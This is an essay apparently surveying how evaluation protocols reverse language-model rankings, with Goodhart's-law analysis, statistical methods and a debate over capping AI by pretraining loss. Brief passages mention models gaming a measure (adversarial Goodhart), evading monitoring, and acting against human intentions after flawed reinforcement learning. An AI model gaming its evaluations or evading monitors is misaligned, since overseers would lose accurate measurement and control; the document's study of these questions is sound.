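When the readout changed from bare words to letters, SmolVLM-256M lost 20.2 points and TinyLLaVA lost 16.4, while Qwen gained 1.8. The order of the three models is still the same in every column because the weaker models lost the most. Qwen's lead over TinyLLaVA grew from 2.8 points to 21.0.

The two smaller models seem to have trouble with the letters rather than the pictures. A model that answers based on the content of the options should change its letter when the options swap places. In an earlier run of the same test, SmolVLM-256M kept the same letter on 401 of the 500 questions, which reversed its answer each time. Qwen kept the same letter on only 7 of the 487 questions with results for both versions.

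A fourth model, SmolVLM-500M, shows how easily a small lead can disappear. It trailed TinyLLaVA by 0.2 points (one question) with bare words but led by 2.8 with the surface-form readout. It trailed by 6.0 points with letters and led by 10.6 with the letters reversed, so swapping two options was enough to change which model scored higher.

Each model kept its own settings across the four readouts, so the change in order comes from the protocol. But SmolVLM-500M ran on different hardware from the others and with simpler image processing, so the comparison can't establish which model is better in general. Such settings affect the results here, since switching to letters lowered SmolVLM-256M's score by 14.4 points in one run on an ordinary processor, compared with 20.2 in the main run.

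SmolVLM-500M and TinyLLaVA also changed places on 104 yes-or-no questions about charts. TinyLLaVA led by four questions (56.7% to 52.9%) with bare words, but trailed by five (53.8% to 58.7%) when the evaluator accepted more spellings. Both models scored close to the 51.9% they would get by always answering "yes", and a gap of this size on so few questions could easily be chance. Qwen led every other model by at least 13 points under all four readouts.

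### How 79 answers can change and the score hardly move

When SmolVLM-500M switched from bare words to letters on the chart questions, 40 wrong answers became right and 39 right answers became wrong. Zeng and colleagues separate the net change in accuracy from the share of questions whose result changed:

net change = (newly right − newly wrong) ÷ number of questions

share changed = (newly right + newly wrong) ÷ number of questions.

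The net change is 1 ÷ 104, or about 1 point, while the share changed is 79 ÷ 104, or 76%. (The paper's summary of results gives 1.9 points for the same comparison, which would be two questions.)

Two models guessing at random would disagree on about half of the questions, or 52. The 79 disagreements here are too many for independent guessing, which suggests that the new readout pushed the model from mostly giving one answer towards mostly giving the other. The right answer was "yes" for 54 questions and "no" for 50. If a model switches from mostly answering "no" to mostly answering "yes", it gains most of the 54 and loses most of the 50, so its score stays nearly the same.

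The number of changed answers also affects how far we can trust the net change. If each of the 79 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, the net result would have a standard deviation of √79, or about 9 questions, which is 8.5 points on this test. In the earlier POPE run, switching to letters changed only 33 of Qwen's 500 results, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points by the same calculation.

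### A choice between two verbs

Restricted and full-vocabulary scoring can disagree even more sharply when a sentence has many good continuations. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the grammar of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, with prompts such as "The author that admires the senators". They compared the logits of the correct verb, "likes", and the incorrect "like". Across 1,200 prompts, the correct verb had the higher logit 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it was never the top token in the full vocabulary.

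By the single-token identity, the on-format rate is zero. This is hardly a failure of grammar, because the sentence could continue with "is", "has" or many other verbs. Full-vocabulary scoring would test whether the model can guess which verb the researchers chose. Two models that never put that verb first would both score 0%, however much their grammar differed.

The choice of scoring also changes which task the model seems to do better. When He and colleagues asked which of two numbers was greater, Pythia ranked the right number above the wrong one only 63% of the time, compared with 75% for verbs. But it ranked the right number first in the full vocabulary nearly as often, because the prompt ended with "Answer:" and left little else to write. The pairwise and full-vocabulary scores were 100% and 96% on naming capital cities, and 100% and 0% on a test of antonyms.

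Similarly, a model's lead early in training may not last, because the output head is still learning too. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the output head learned. Early on, the model with the fastest head had a validation loss (its error in predicting unseen text) 1.20 nats below the baseline. By the end, the losses of all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other, though each setting had only one run.

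### Small models against large ones

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on ten multiple-choice datasets. In one test, each model saw the question and its options and wrote an answer. For the other, they turned every option into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is rain", and took the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is

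exp(−average log-probability of the statement's tokens),

so the lowest perplexity belongs to the statement whose tokens the model finds most probable on average.

Small models often did better with statements, while large models did much better when they wrote an answer, so larger models had a far smaller advantage under the statement test. Instruction tuning had little effect on the statement scores, but it lowered the model size at which written answers became the better method. A large lead on one test can shrink a great deal on the other because the two tests reward different skills. A model that scores each statement separately never compares the options.

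As a control, Bondielli and colleagues tested 51 of the models with a more common kind of likelihood scoring, in which the prompt contains the question and all the options before the evaluator scores each one. Accuracy still rose with size, at about the same rate as for written answers (the slopes did not differ significantly, p = 0.58). But the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.54, so many individual models must have moved up or down relative to others of similar size.

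*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a larger change from asking models to be brief. Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, using greedy decoding. On 115 of the problems, models with at most 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim suspected that the larger models were getting these problems wrong because they wrote too much, and retested three small and four large models on them with a prompt that asked for a short reply.

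The large models' median reply length fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The table shows the small models' lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Problems | Usual prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | +13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU science and maths | 11 | +27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | +71.4 | +18.8 |
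| CommonsenseQA | 29 | +56.0 | +21.6 |
| BoolQ (questions on a passage) | 34 | +23.5 | +24.3 |
| All | 115 | +44.2 | +14.8 |

The small models still lead overall, so the reversal in the title applies to only two benchmarks, which have 24 problems in total. On GSM8K, the large models' new lead of 7.7 points amounts to one problem out of 13.

The way Hakim chose the problems also makes a smaller gap likely under a new prompt. Some of the 115 problems will have favoured small models by luck. Greedy decoding with the same prompt should reproduce those lucky results in the control condition, but almost any new prompt would change some of them. Testing a reworded prompt that did not ask for brevity would show how much of the reduction comes from this selection effect. Hakim also acknowledges choosing large models that were especially prone to overlong answers, and describes the reduction in the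 gap as an upper bound.

Besides changing the length of replies, the brief prompt told the model to answer with a letter on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. The usual prompt did not, and the parser mainly looked for a letter. Some of the large models' gain may therefore come from the parser being able to read more of their answers. Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the parser had read 98.5% of them correctly. This suggests few parsing errors across the full set, but they could be more common among problems selected because large models had apparently failed them.

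The paper also describes its models inconsistently. It refers to 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters but lists only four, and it gives two different lists of the seven models in the retest.

Long answers may well hurt large models on some easy problems, since the small models' scores barely changed when the prompt asked for brevity. But the experiment doesn't show that brevity would reverse the order of large and small models on a whole benchmark. Under the usual prompt, the larger models did better on 715 of the 1,485 problems, more than six times the 115 problems in the retest.

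## What the cases share, and where Goodhart's law applies

In the cases so far, one change of protocol turned a 47-point gain into a 25-point loss, while another widened a lead from 3 points to 21 without changing the order. For each of twelve results, the table shows the lead under both protocols, calculated as the first option's score minus the second's.

| Comparison | Protocols | Lead in points | What changed | Matched? | Likely cause |
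|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: digit-row repair, attention adapter | Restricted scoring in an older and a newer test | +9.8 → −35.3 | Order | No | Different prompts and trained weights |
| Counting: digit-row repair, no fix | Restricted → free generation | +46.7 → −25.5 | Order | Yes | Restricted scoring hides low digit logits |
| Counting: tripled digit rows, no fix | Restricted → full vocabulary | 0 → +26.5 | Size | Yes | Restricted scoring already removes competing tokens |
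| Multiple choice: answer repair, no repair | Unconstrained → constrained decoding | +6.6 → −2.2 | Order | Yes | Both recover unreadable answers, and the repair adds wrong ones |
| Structured output: one-pass, two-pass (GSM8K) | No mask → mask | −3.5 → +1.5 | Order | Yes | The mask and the second pass both repair the format |
| Structured output: tuned DeepSeek, base DeepSeek | No mask → JSON mask | −7.7 → +48.7 | Order | Apparently | Unclear, perhaps a lenient grader |
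| Editing: plain fine-tuning, ROME | Evaluator cuts the reply → model decides when to stop | +4.6 → −27.6 | Order | Yes | Cutting the reply hides a failure to stop |
| Reinforcement learning: DeepScaleR, its base model | 1 sample → 128 samples | +7.6 → −2.0 | Order | Yes | Reliability against variety |
| Reinforcement learning: GRPO, BBG | 1 sample → 4 samples | +1.9 → −1.7 | Order | Yes | Reliability against variety |
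| Reinforcement learning: format-only reward, no training | Original → standardised base score | +13.8 → −1.1 | Order | No | Low original base score |
| Whole models: LLaMA-65B, Falcon-40B | Original MMLU code → Harness | +7.8 → −3.9 | Order | Nearly | Unclear |
| Whole models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TinyLLaVA | Words → letters | +2.8 → +21.0 | Size | Yes | The weaker model handles letters badly |

Ten of the twelve rankings reverse, and seven of those reversals come from matched comparisons. This count doesn't show how often rankings reverse in general, because most of these researchers were looking for protocol effects. Only three of the matched reversals are between rival fixes: one-pass versus two-pass formatting, plain fine-tuning versus ROME, and GRPO versus BBG. The other four compare a changed model with the model it started from.

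### Why the rankings changed

To give a user a correct written answer, a model has to work out the answer, rank it above everything else it might write, put it in a readable form, and stop. Some protocols do part of this work for the model. Under restricted scoring, the answer doesn't have to outrank tokens outside the allowed set, and if the protocol cuts the reply at the right length, the model doesn't have to stop on its own. A fix can then damage the model's ability to do these steps without lowering its score.

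A linear probe is the extreme case, because it does all the reading out itself. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of seven chat models, which gave the correct length of a list on roughly 30% to 89% of prompts. The probes recovered the true length on 92% to 98%. Even on the prompts that the models got wrong, the probes were right on 85% to 96%. Probes trained to recover the number that the model actually wrote did worse on those prompts, at 40% to 76%. A score near 95% and a score near 30% can therefore describe the same model, depending on who does the reading. (The probes did not work for lengths outside the range they were trained on.)

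Another cause is overlap, where the fix and the protocol repair the same fault. Tripling the digit rows and allowing only digits both prevent a line break from scoring highest, so tripling gains nothing under restricted scoring. As the multiple-choice case showed, overlap alone can't make a fix worse than no fix.

When two fixes are compared, however, an overlap between one of them and the decoding protocol can alone reverse their order. Suppose fix A gains 10 points by making answers readable and fix B gains 6 by improving the reasoning. A mask that makes every answer readable cuts A's gain to zero and puts B ahead by 6. Two-pass formatting seems to have lost its lead in much this way, because it relied on a second model to make answers readable and the mask did the same for the one-pass method.

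In reinforcement learning, one protocol rewards reliability on a single attempt and the other rewards variety over several. Both measurements are valid, so a better grader would not make them agree.

A badly measured baseline can change how much a fix appears to help, even if the fix works equally well under both protocols. This probably happened with the format-only reward.

### Optimising a score or misreading it

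Goodhart's law may not cover all of these cases. Under the narrow definition in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A proxy is whatever someone measures in place of the goal, such as restricted accuracy in place of correct answers in a chat window.

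Developers can optimise a benchmark score by training a fix on it, or by trying many fixes and keeping the one that scores highest. Both can weaken the link between the score and the goal. But people can also misread a score that no one has optimised, for example by assuming that a model that picks the right digit from nine will write the right digit in free text. In that case, the gap between the score and the goal was there from the start.

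Under teacher forcing, for example, the usual token-by-token score barely separated the facts that Llama3-8B had learned from those it hadn't. Nobody had edited the model or selected it for its score, so optimisation can't have caused the problem. A developer who chose an editing method by its teacher-forced score could add a Goodhart effect to a measure that was already poor.

A Goodhart effect tends to get worse with more optimisation, unlike a misreading, which stays the same size however many fixes the developer tries.

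Misreading and selection are not always easy to tell apart, because selection can happen without any one developer doing it. If fifty teams each test one fix and only the five with the largest gains publish, readers see a selected set of results even though nobody planned the selection. Some of the inflated gains in reinforcement learning may have arisen this way, since a team whose base model happened to score low would have had a more impressive result to publish. I would still keep misreading separate, because a team can make that mistake after testing only one fix.

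### Which variant fits which case

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants, which often occur together. **Regressional Goodhart** needs only chance. If

score = true value + random error,

then choosing the highest score selects for lucky errors as well as for high true values. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

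Suppose a developer tries 20 fixes whose true gains average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. True gains then account for 2² ÷ (2² + 4²), or a fifth, of the variance in the measured gains. If the true gains and the errors are both normally distributed, on average a fifth of the highest measured gain is real.

| Fixes tried | Winner's average measured gain | Winner's average true gain |
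|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

Trying 80 more fixes adds 2.9 points to the winning score but only about 0.6 to the true gain.

Now suppose the 4-point error is a real effect that exists only under restricted scoring, rather than luck. The winner's gain in use is still about 1.7 points. If the error were luck, a retest on fresh questions would also show a gain of about 1.7 points. But because the error comes from the protocol, fresh questions scored in the same way will show a gain of 8.4 points again, and the developer will take this as confirmation.

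Selection still helps in this example, though by less than the scores suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, especially on how likely very large gaps are. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. A single fix with a very large gap can make selection worse than choosing at random. If a 21st fix gained 47 points under restricted scoring but lost 25 points in use, much like the digit-row repair, the developer would select it almost every time.

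In **extremal Goodhart**, selection pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that gives wrong readings in winds stronger than it was designed for.

Coverage in the multiple-choice case looks similar. Accuracy rose when the answer repair raised coverage from 31% to 49%, but fell when it raised coverage from 62% to 68%. The similarity is imperfect because the 62% and 68% figures come from a different decoder, which may matter more than the level of coverage.

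**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention that changes how the measure and the goal are produced. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the measure without the students learning anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against a learned score, gives a subtler example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but a system that learns to write longer answers will not necessarily become more informative.

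This variant fits the digit-row repair best. Among unmodified models, choosing the right digit and writing it in free text are presumably correlated, because both depend on how well the model counts. Garcia intervened only on the nine rows that restricted scoring compares, and the restricted and free-text scores moved in opposite directions.

Similarly, training on one prompt format raised the score in that format without improving counting in another. Garcia trained digit rows on counting questions in everyday language, which raised accuracy by 52.9 points, to 65.2%, on kinds of object not in the training data. On the synthetic passages, the model with these trained rows scored 18.0%, compared with 20.7% for the unmodified model.

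Reinforcement learning can also produce a causal Goodhart effect, but only if the developer's goal is to solve as many problems as possible over many attempts. Training raises pass@1 partly by making the model favor answers it already gives often. If the goal is a good single answer, pass@1 measures it directly, and a fall in pass@256 is a drawback rather than a Goodhart effect.

**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when another party with different goals changes their behaviour in response to the measure. None of the twelve comparisons is a clear case. Teams that reported low baselines had something to gain from them, but carelessness would produce the same figures. The other party could also be the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats this as beyond the models it tested in 2022 but plausible for more capable ones.

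### A current test: limiting AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure when they set safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). This is the same measure used earlier to choose between statements. Its natural logarithm, the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens, is called the loss.

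If a model gives four successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it chose among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is a teacher-forced measure over the full vocabulary, but it uses the correct token's probability, not just whether that token ranks first. The proposal concerns pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins.

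Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since an ideal code uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. Pachocki therefore considers progress in compression key to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI published its own measurements, although they give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

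Unlike a benchmark, the measure needs no parser, answer format or sampling settings, so it avoids several of the causes in the table. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the measure has also held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan describes the proposal as a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that each company would commit not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects to using loss as the basis for such a limit.

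The main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on a combined measure of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

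The ranking reverses here, but the comparison isn't matched. Loss was measured on the model before reinforcement learning and capability on the finished model, so the weights differ as well as the measure. The reversal isn't a Goodhart effect either, because these models came out before anyone proposed a limit. Loss never included the effects of reinforcement learning, so treating it as a measure of total capability is a misreading.

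Kaplan's second objection, that companies could easily game the measure, does describe an adversarial Goodhart effect. Developers normally want the lowest possible loss, but a company close to a limit would want to report a higher one. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that changes to training could raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can change a model's loss and perplexity even if the model compresses the text equally well. Suppose the negative logs of the probabilities for a text add up to 500. Split into 250 tokens, the text has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4. Split into 200 tokens, it has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and notes a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change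 of tokenizer with GPT-4o. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan also warns against comparing the height of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove the tokenizer problem but would not prevent the gaming through training that Kaplan describes.

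The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Capability would then rise while loss stayed at the limit, making loss a worse guide to capability than it is now. That would also be a Goodhart effect, though so far it is only a prediction. Kaplan considers the shift dangerous because reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

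OpenAI's figures partly support both sides. Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. But loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, and a limit would now restrict more of what makes new models stronger.

Pachocki's limits would also draw on measurements other than loss, and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss can't replace any of these, but measuring the first two requires running the finished model on tasks, which involves choices of prompt, length limit, number of samples and grader that perplexity avoids.

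## How to compare fixes so that the result does not hinge on one protocol

A comparison of fixes should start with a written claim, because a benchmark score can support several claims and each needs its own protocol.

| Claim | Protocol that tests it |
|---|---|
| The information is present in the model | Restricted scoring or a probe, alongside the score for guessing under the same restrictions |
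| The model prefers the right answer | Comparing the right answer with realistic wrong ones, in several spellings and option orders |
| The model answers correctly in use | The product's own prompt, decoder, length limit and parser |

### Testing whether the information is present

Restricted scoring was misleading in several earlier cases because people used it to predict free-text results. It suits the first claim much better, since a model can know a fact and still phrase it in a way the grader rejects.

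In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) asked models 19,137 questions drawn from YAGO, a database of facts. In the restricted condition, the decoder could output only names from a list of possible answers. They scored replies by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gives. The restriction raised the F1 of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3% to 46.0% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.8% to 33.0%.

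Part of the gain came from the grading. When a model writing freely was asked what the Washington Square Arch is made from, it answered "marble", which did not match the reference answer, "Tuckahoe marble". With the restriction, it gave the full name.

The list also helps the model by narrowing the possible answers, since a question about awards comes with a list of awards. To measure this effect, El Hamdani and colleagues replaced the short lists with one list of 3.6 million names. The 70B model then scored 35.8%, so only 3.5 of its 13.7 extra points came from having to write a recognised name, and the other 10.2 came from narrowing the choice. For the 8B model, 8.3 points came from having to write a recognised name and 3.9 from narrowing the choice. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 5.1%, so the models knew a good deal. Anyone who reports a restricted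 score should also report how long the list was and what score guessing from it would get.

El Hamdani and colleagues also point out that the 8B model with the restriction beats the 70B model without it. That comparison changes both the model and the protocol. When both models use the same protocol, whichever one it is, the 70B model leads by more than 11 points.

### Filling in the grid

If the claim is about how well a fix works in deployment, the team should write down the deployment protocol before seeing any results. Otherwise it can find a reason to prefer whichever protocol favours its fix. The protocol covers the prompt, sampling settings, length limit, parser and what counts as a right answer. If the product masks its output, the test should mask it too.

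The next step is to fill in a grid of matched comparisons, with one row for the unmodified model, one for each fix, and a column for each protocol. A fix retrained for the second protocol needs its own row. A separate row would have prevented the unmatched figures in the counting study.

Researchers should make as many attempts to find a good prompt, temperature and length limit for the unmodified model as they do for the fixes, using questions that are not in the final test. This can conflict with keeping the prompt the same across models. One solution is to report results both with a shared prompt, which isolates the effect of the weights, and with each model's best prompt, which shows which finished system is better.

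The team should report each accuracy figure with the on-format rate for single-token answers, the share of replies the parser could not read, and the share that reached the length limit. Unreadable replies should count as wrong in the main score.

It also helps to save the prompts, token identifiers and raw logits from each test. Zeng and colleagues did this for their image tests, and an independent script reproduced all 16,140 of the decisions they checked. With these records, a team can later try another restricted readout or parser without rerunning the model, although a new prompt still needs a new run.

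### Statistics for the comparison

**Paired tests.** Two fixes tested on the same questions tend to find the same ones hard, so comparing them question by question removes much of the noise. McNemar's test does this for right-or-wrong answers. If only fix A is right on *a* questions and only fix B is right on *b*, then

z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b).

A value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The approximation is poor when few answers differ, so *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library for such comparisons, switches to an exact version when fewer than 25 answers differ. When several questions share a passage or an image, their results are not independent, so the team should resample whole groups of questions to get a confidence interval.

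**The interaction.** A difference that is significant under one protocol and not under another does not establish that the protocols disagree. The team needs an interval for the interaction itself. Score each question as 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. Then, for each question,

change in A's advantage = score under the first protocol − score under the second.

The interaction is the average of these changes, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions.

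A confidence interval computed by resampling questions treats the trained weights as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. If a fix involves training, the team should train it at least three times with different random seeds and average each question's score over the runs before averaging over questions. The team can also check its method by comparing two sets of replies from the same model, where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this null test and cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

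Comparing several fixes makes a false difference more likely unless the tests are corrected for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. Without a correction, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, compared with the intended 5%. With six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

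Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that falls below the one before it to match. The number of comparisons should include those the team made but did not report. The correction doesn't reduce the winning fix's inflated gain, so the team should also retest that fix on fresh questions under the deployment protocol.

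### A worked example

Suppose a team has two fixes for a product that shows users free text. All the counts here are invented.

| Out of 500 questions | No fix | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, restricted scoring | 250 | 340 | 310 |
| Right, full vocabulary | 200 | 136 | 279 |
| On-format rate | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Right, free generation | 230 | 245 | 290 |
| No readable answer, free generation | 40 | 110 | 15 |
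| Unreadable because of the length limit | 30 | 85 | 10 |

A leads B by 6 points under restricted scoring and trails by 9 in free generation. Under restricted scoring, A alone answers 70 questions correctly and B alone answers 40, so z = (70 − 40) ÷ √(70 + 40), or 2.9. In free generation, A alone answers 45 correctly and B alone answers 90, so z = (45 − 90) ÷ √(45 + 90), or −3.9. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

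For the interaction, the team counts how A's advantage changes from free generation to restricted scoring on each question:

| Change in A's advantage | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 90 | 340 | 45 | 5 |

The changes add up to 75, or 15 points over 500 questions. Their standard deviation is 0.67, so the standard error is 0.67 ÷ √500, or 3.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 21. The interval excludes zero, so the protocol changes the comparison between the fixes, and their order reverses.

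The team made three comparisons in free generation. B beats no fix. The model answers 95 questions correctly only with B and 35 only without it. The p-value for B against A is about 0.0001, or 0.0002 after Holm's correction. A gains 3 points over no fix, but with p = 0.14, the team can't conclude that A helps users.

The interval for B's lead over A runs from 4.5 to 13.5 points. If the true standard error were twice as large, it would run from about 0 to 18, so the team also checks other training runs. The table shows the middle of three runs for each fix. In the other two, A got 235 and 255 answers right and B got 281 and 296, so every run of B beat every run of A.

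The verdict is to ship B, subject to a retest on fresh questions. A may still be worth keeping. When A's reply is readable, it is right 63% of the time (245 of 390), compared with 60% for B, though the two percentages cover different sets of questions. Most of A's unreadable replies hit the length limit, so the team could train A to answer sooner and test the result as a third fix.

### Truthfulness methods under six controls

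*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) applied many of these checks to methods meant to make a model more truthful as it generates text. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model judged whether each reply was both truthful and informative.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small trained adapter that adjusts the logits seemed to gain 7.5 points over greedy decoding. Sun then added six controls:

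- training data from a different benchmark;
- more than one judge;
- comparison with simple changes to the sampling settings;
- separate scores for replies of similar length and for replies that were not refusals;
- confidence intervals;
- repeated runs with different seeds.

The adapter ended up 2.0 points below greedy decoding. The table gives the results on all 817 questions.

| Method | Change in points | 95% interval | Answers fixed | Answers broken | p-value |
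|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | +1.0 | −1.6 to +3.5 | 61 | 53 | 0.489 |
| Trained adapter | −2.0 | −4.9 to +1.1 | 72 | 88 | 0.225 |
| Self-critique | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 | 68 | 43 | 0.021 |

The adapter's loss could easily be chance, so the original gain has no support on this model. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its answer, is the only significant result before correction. Holm's correction for the three rows raises its p-value to 0.063, so that gain is uncertain.

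Sun attributes most of the original 7.5-point gain to test questions in the training data, because the gain fell to 1.0 point when the training data came from elsewhere. But in another experiment, an adapter trained on about the same share of the test questions scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding. The size of the test may explain some of the inconsistency. The 1.0-point gain was measured on only 100 questions, and the standard error of a difference would be about 4.4 points if the adapter changed a fifth of the answers, as it did on the full test. Self-critique's gain also shrank, from 12.0 points on 100 questions to 3.1 on the full test.

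The choice of judge affected the result more than any other control. On the 100-question test, the adapter's effect was +1.0 with one judge, −3.0 with the same judge and a more detailed prompt, and −21.0 with a different judge. A team that uses a model as its grader should compare the model's grades with human ratings on a sample of replies before trusting any small difference.

### One comparison under 24 protocols

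In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system for Korean policy reports. Five model-based agents plan the search, retrieve passages, choose among drafts, write the answer and check it. They mainly compared this system with a simple one that retrieves passages and answers in one call. The test had 100 questions, including 10 with no answer in the reports.

Khoeurn and colleagues saved the replies from repeated runs and varied six evaluation choices. The table shows how four of these choices changed MARO's lead in correctness, which is scored from 0 to 2. Unless a row changes one of these settings, the figures use Qwen3-14B, all 100 questions, three runs and a judge that saw the system's intermediate steps.

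| Choice | MARO's lead | MARO's lead with the other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | First run: +0.150 | Three runs: +0.060 |
| Model writing the answers | Qwen3-14B: +0.060 | EXAONE 4.0 32B: −0.118 |
| What the judge saw | Intermediate steps: +0.060 | Answer only: −0.010 |
| Questions | Answerable only: +0.141 | All: +0.060 |

The other two choices were how to classify refusals and how to count the evidence each system retrieved. Refusals explain the last row. The simple system declined all 10 unanswerable questions, which earned it full credit, but it also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. MARO usually reported that the evidence was missing but then gave a related figure anyway.

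As a control for the judge, Khoeurn and colleagues also had it grade the same 100 answers with and without a record of MARO's checking step. The scores matched on 95 answers, and the other five all scored higher with the record.

Over all 24 combinations, MARO's lead in correctness ranged from −0.121 to +0.233. The interval was above zero in four combinations and included zero in the other 20, so no protocol gave good evidence that MARO was worse. Its lead in completeness, meaning how many of the required points an answer covered, was above zero in all 12 combinations tested.

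Khoeurn and colleagues call a verdict protocol-robust if every protocol gives an interval on the same side of zero. None of their 11 comparisons between systems passed this test for correctness, and seven changed sign. Four passed for completeness. The standard is strict because one noisy protocol is enough to make a comparison fail, and many of their protocols used a single run.

Even a robust result isn't enough to decide which system to use. Two simplified versions of MARO, without the planner, selector or verifier, had about the same advantage in completeness over the simple system as full MARO, which needed at least 3.4 times as many model calls as the simple system.

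### Training every model before the test

A more drastic way to reduce the influence of the protocol is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before scoring it, so that no model has an advantage from having seen similar tasks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) proposed this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

In the 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. They used Kendall's tau:

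tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with the extra training. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks then ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

This may help less in choosing between fixes to one model. After the training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Fixes to the same model share that pretraining, so their rankings may agree much less.

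The method takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 fine-tuned models and tried three learning rates for each. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the method took about 32 times as long as ordinary testing for a small model on GSM8K. Results also depend on the training data. The same model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points across four different datasets of 1,000 examples each.

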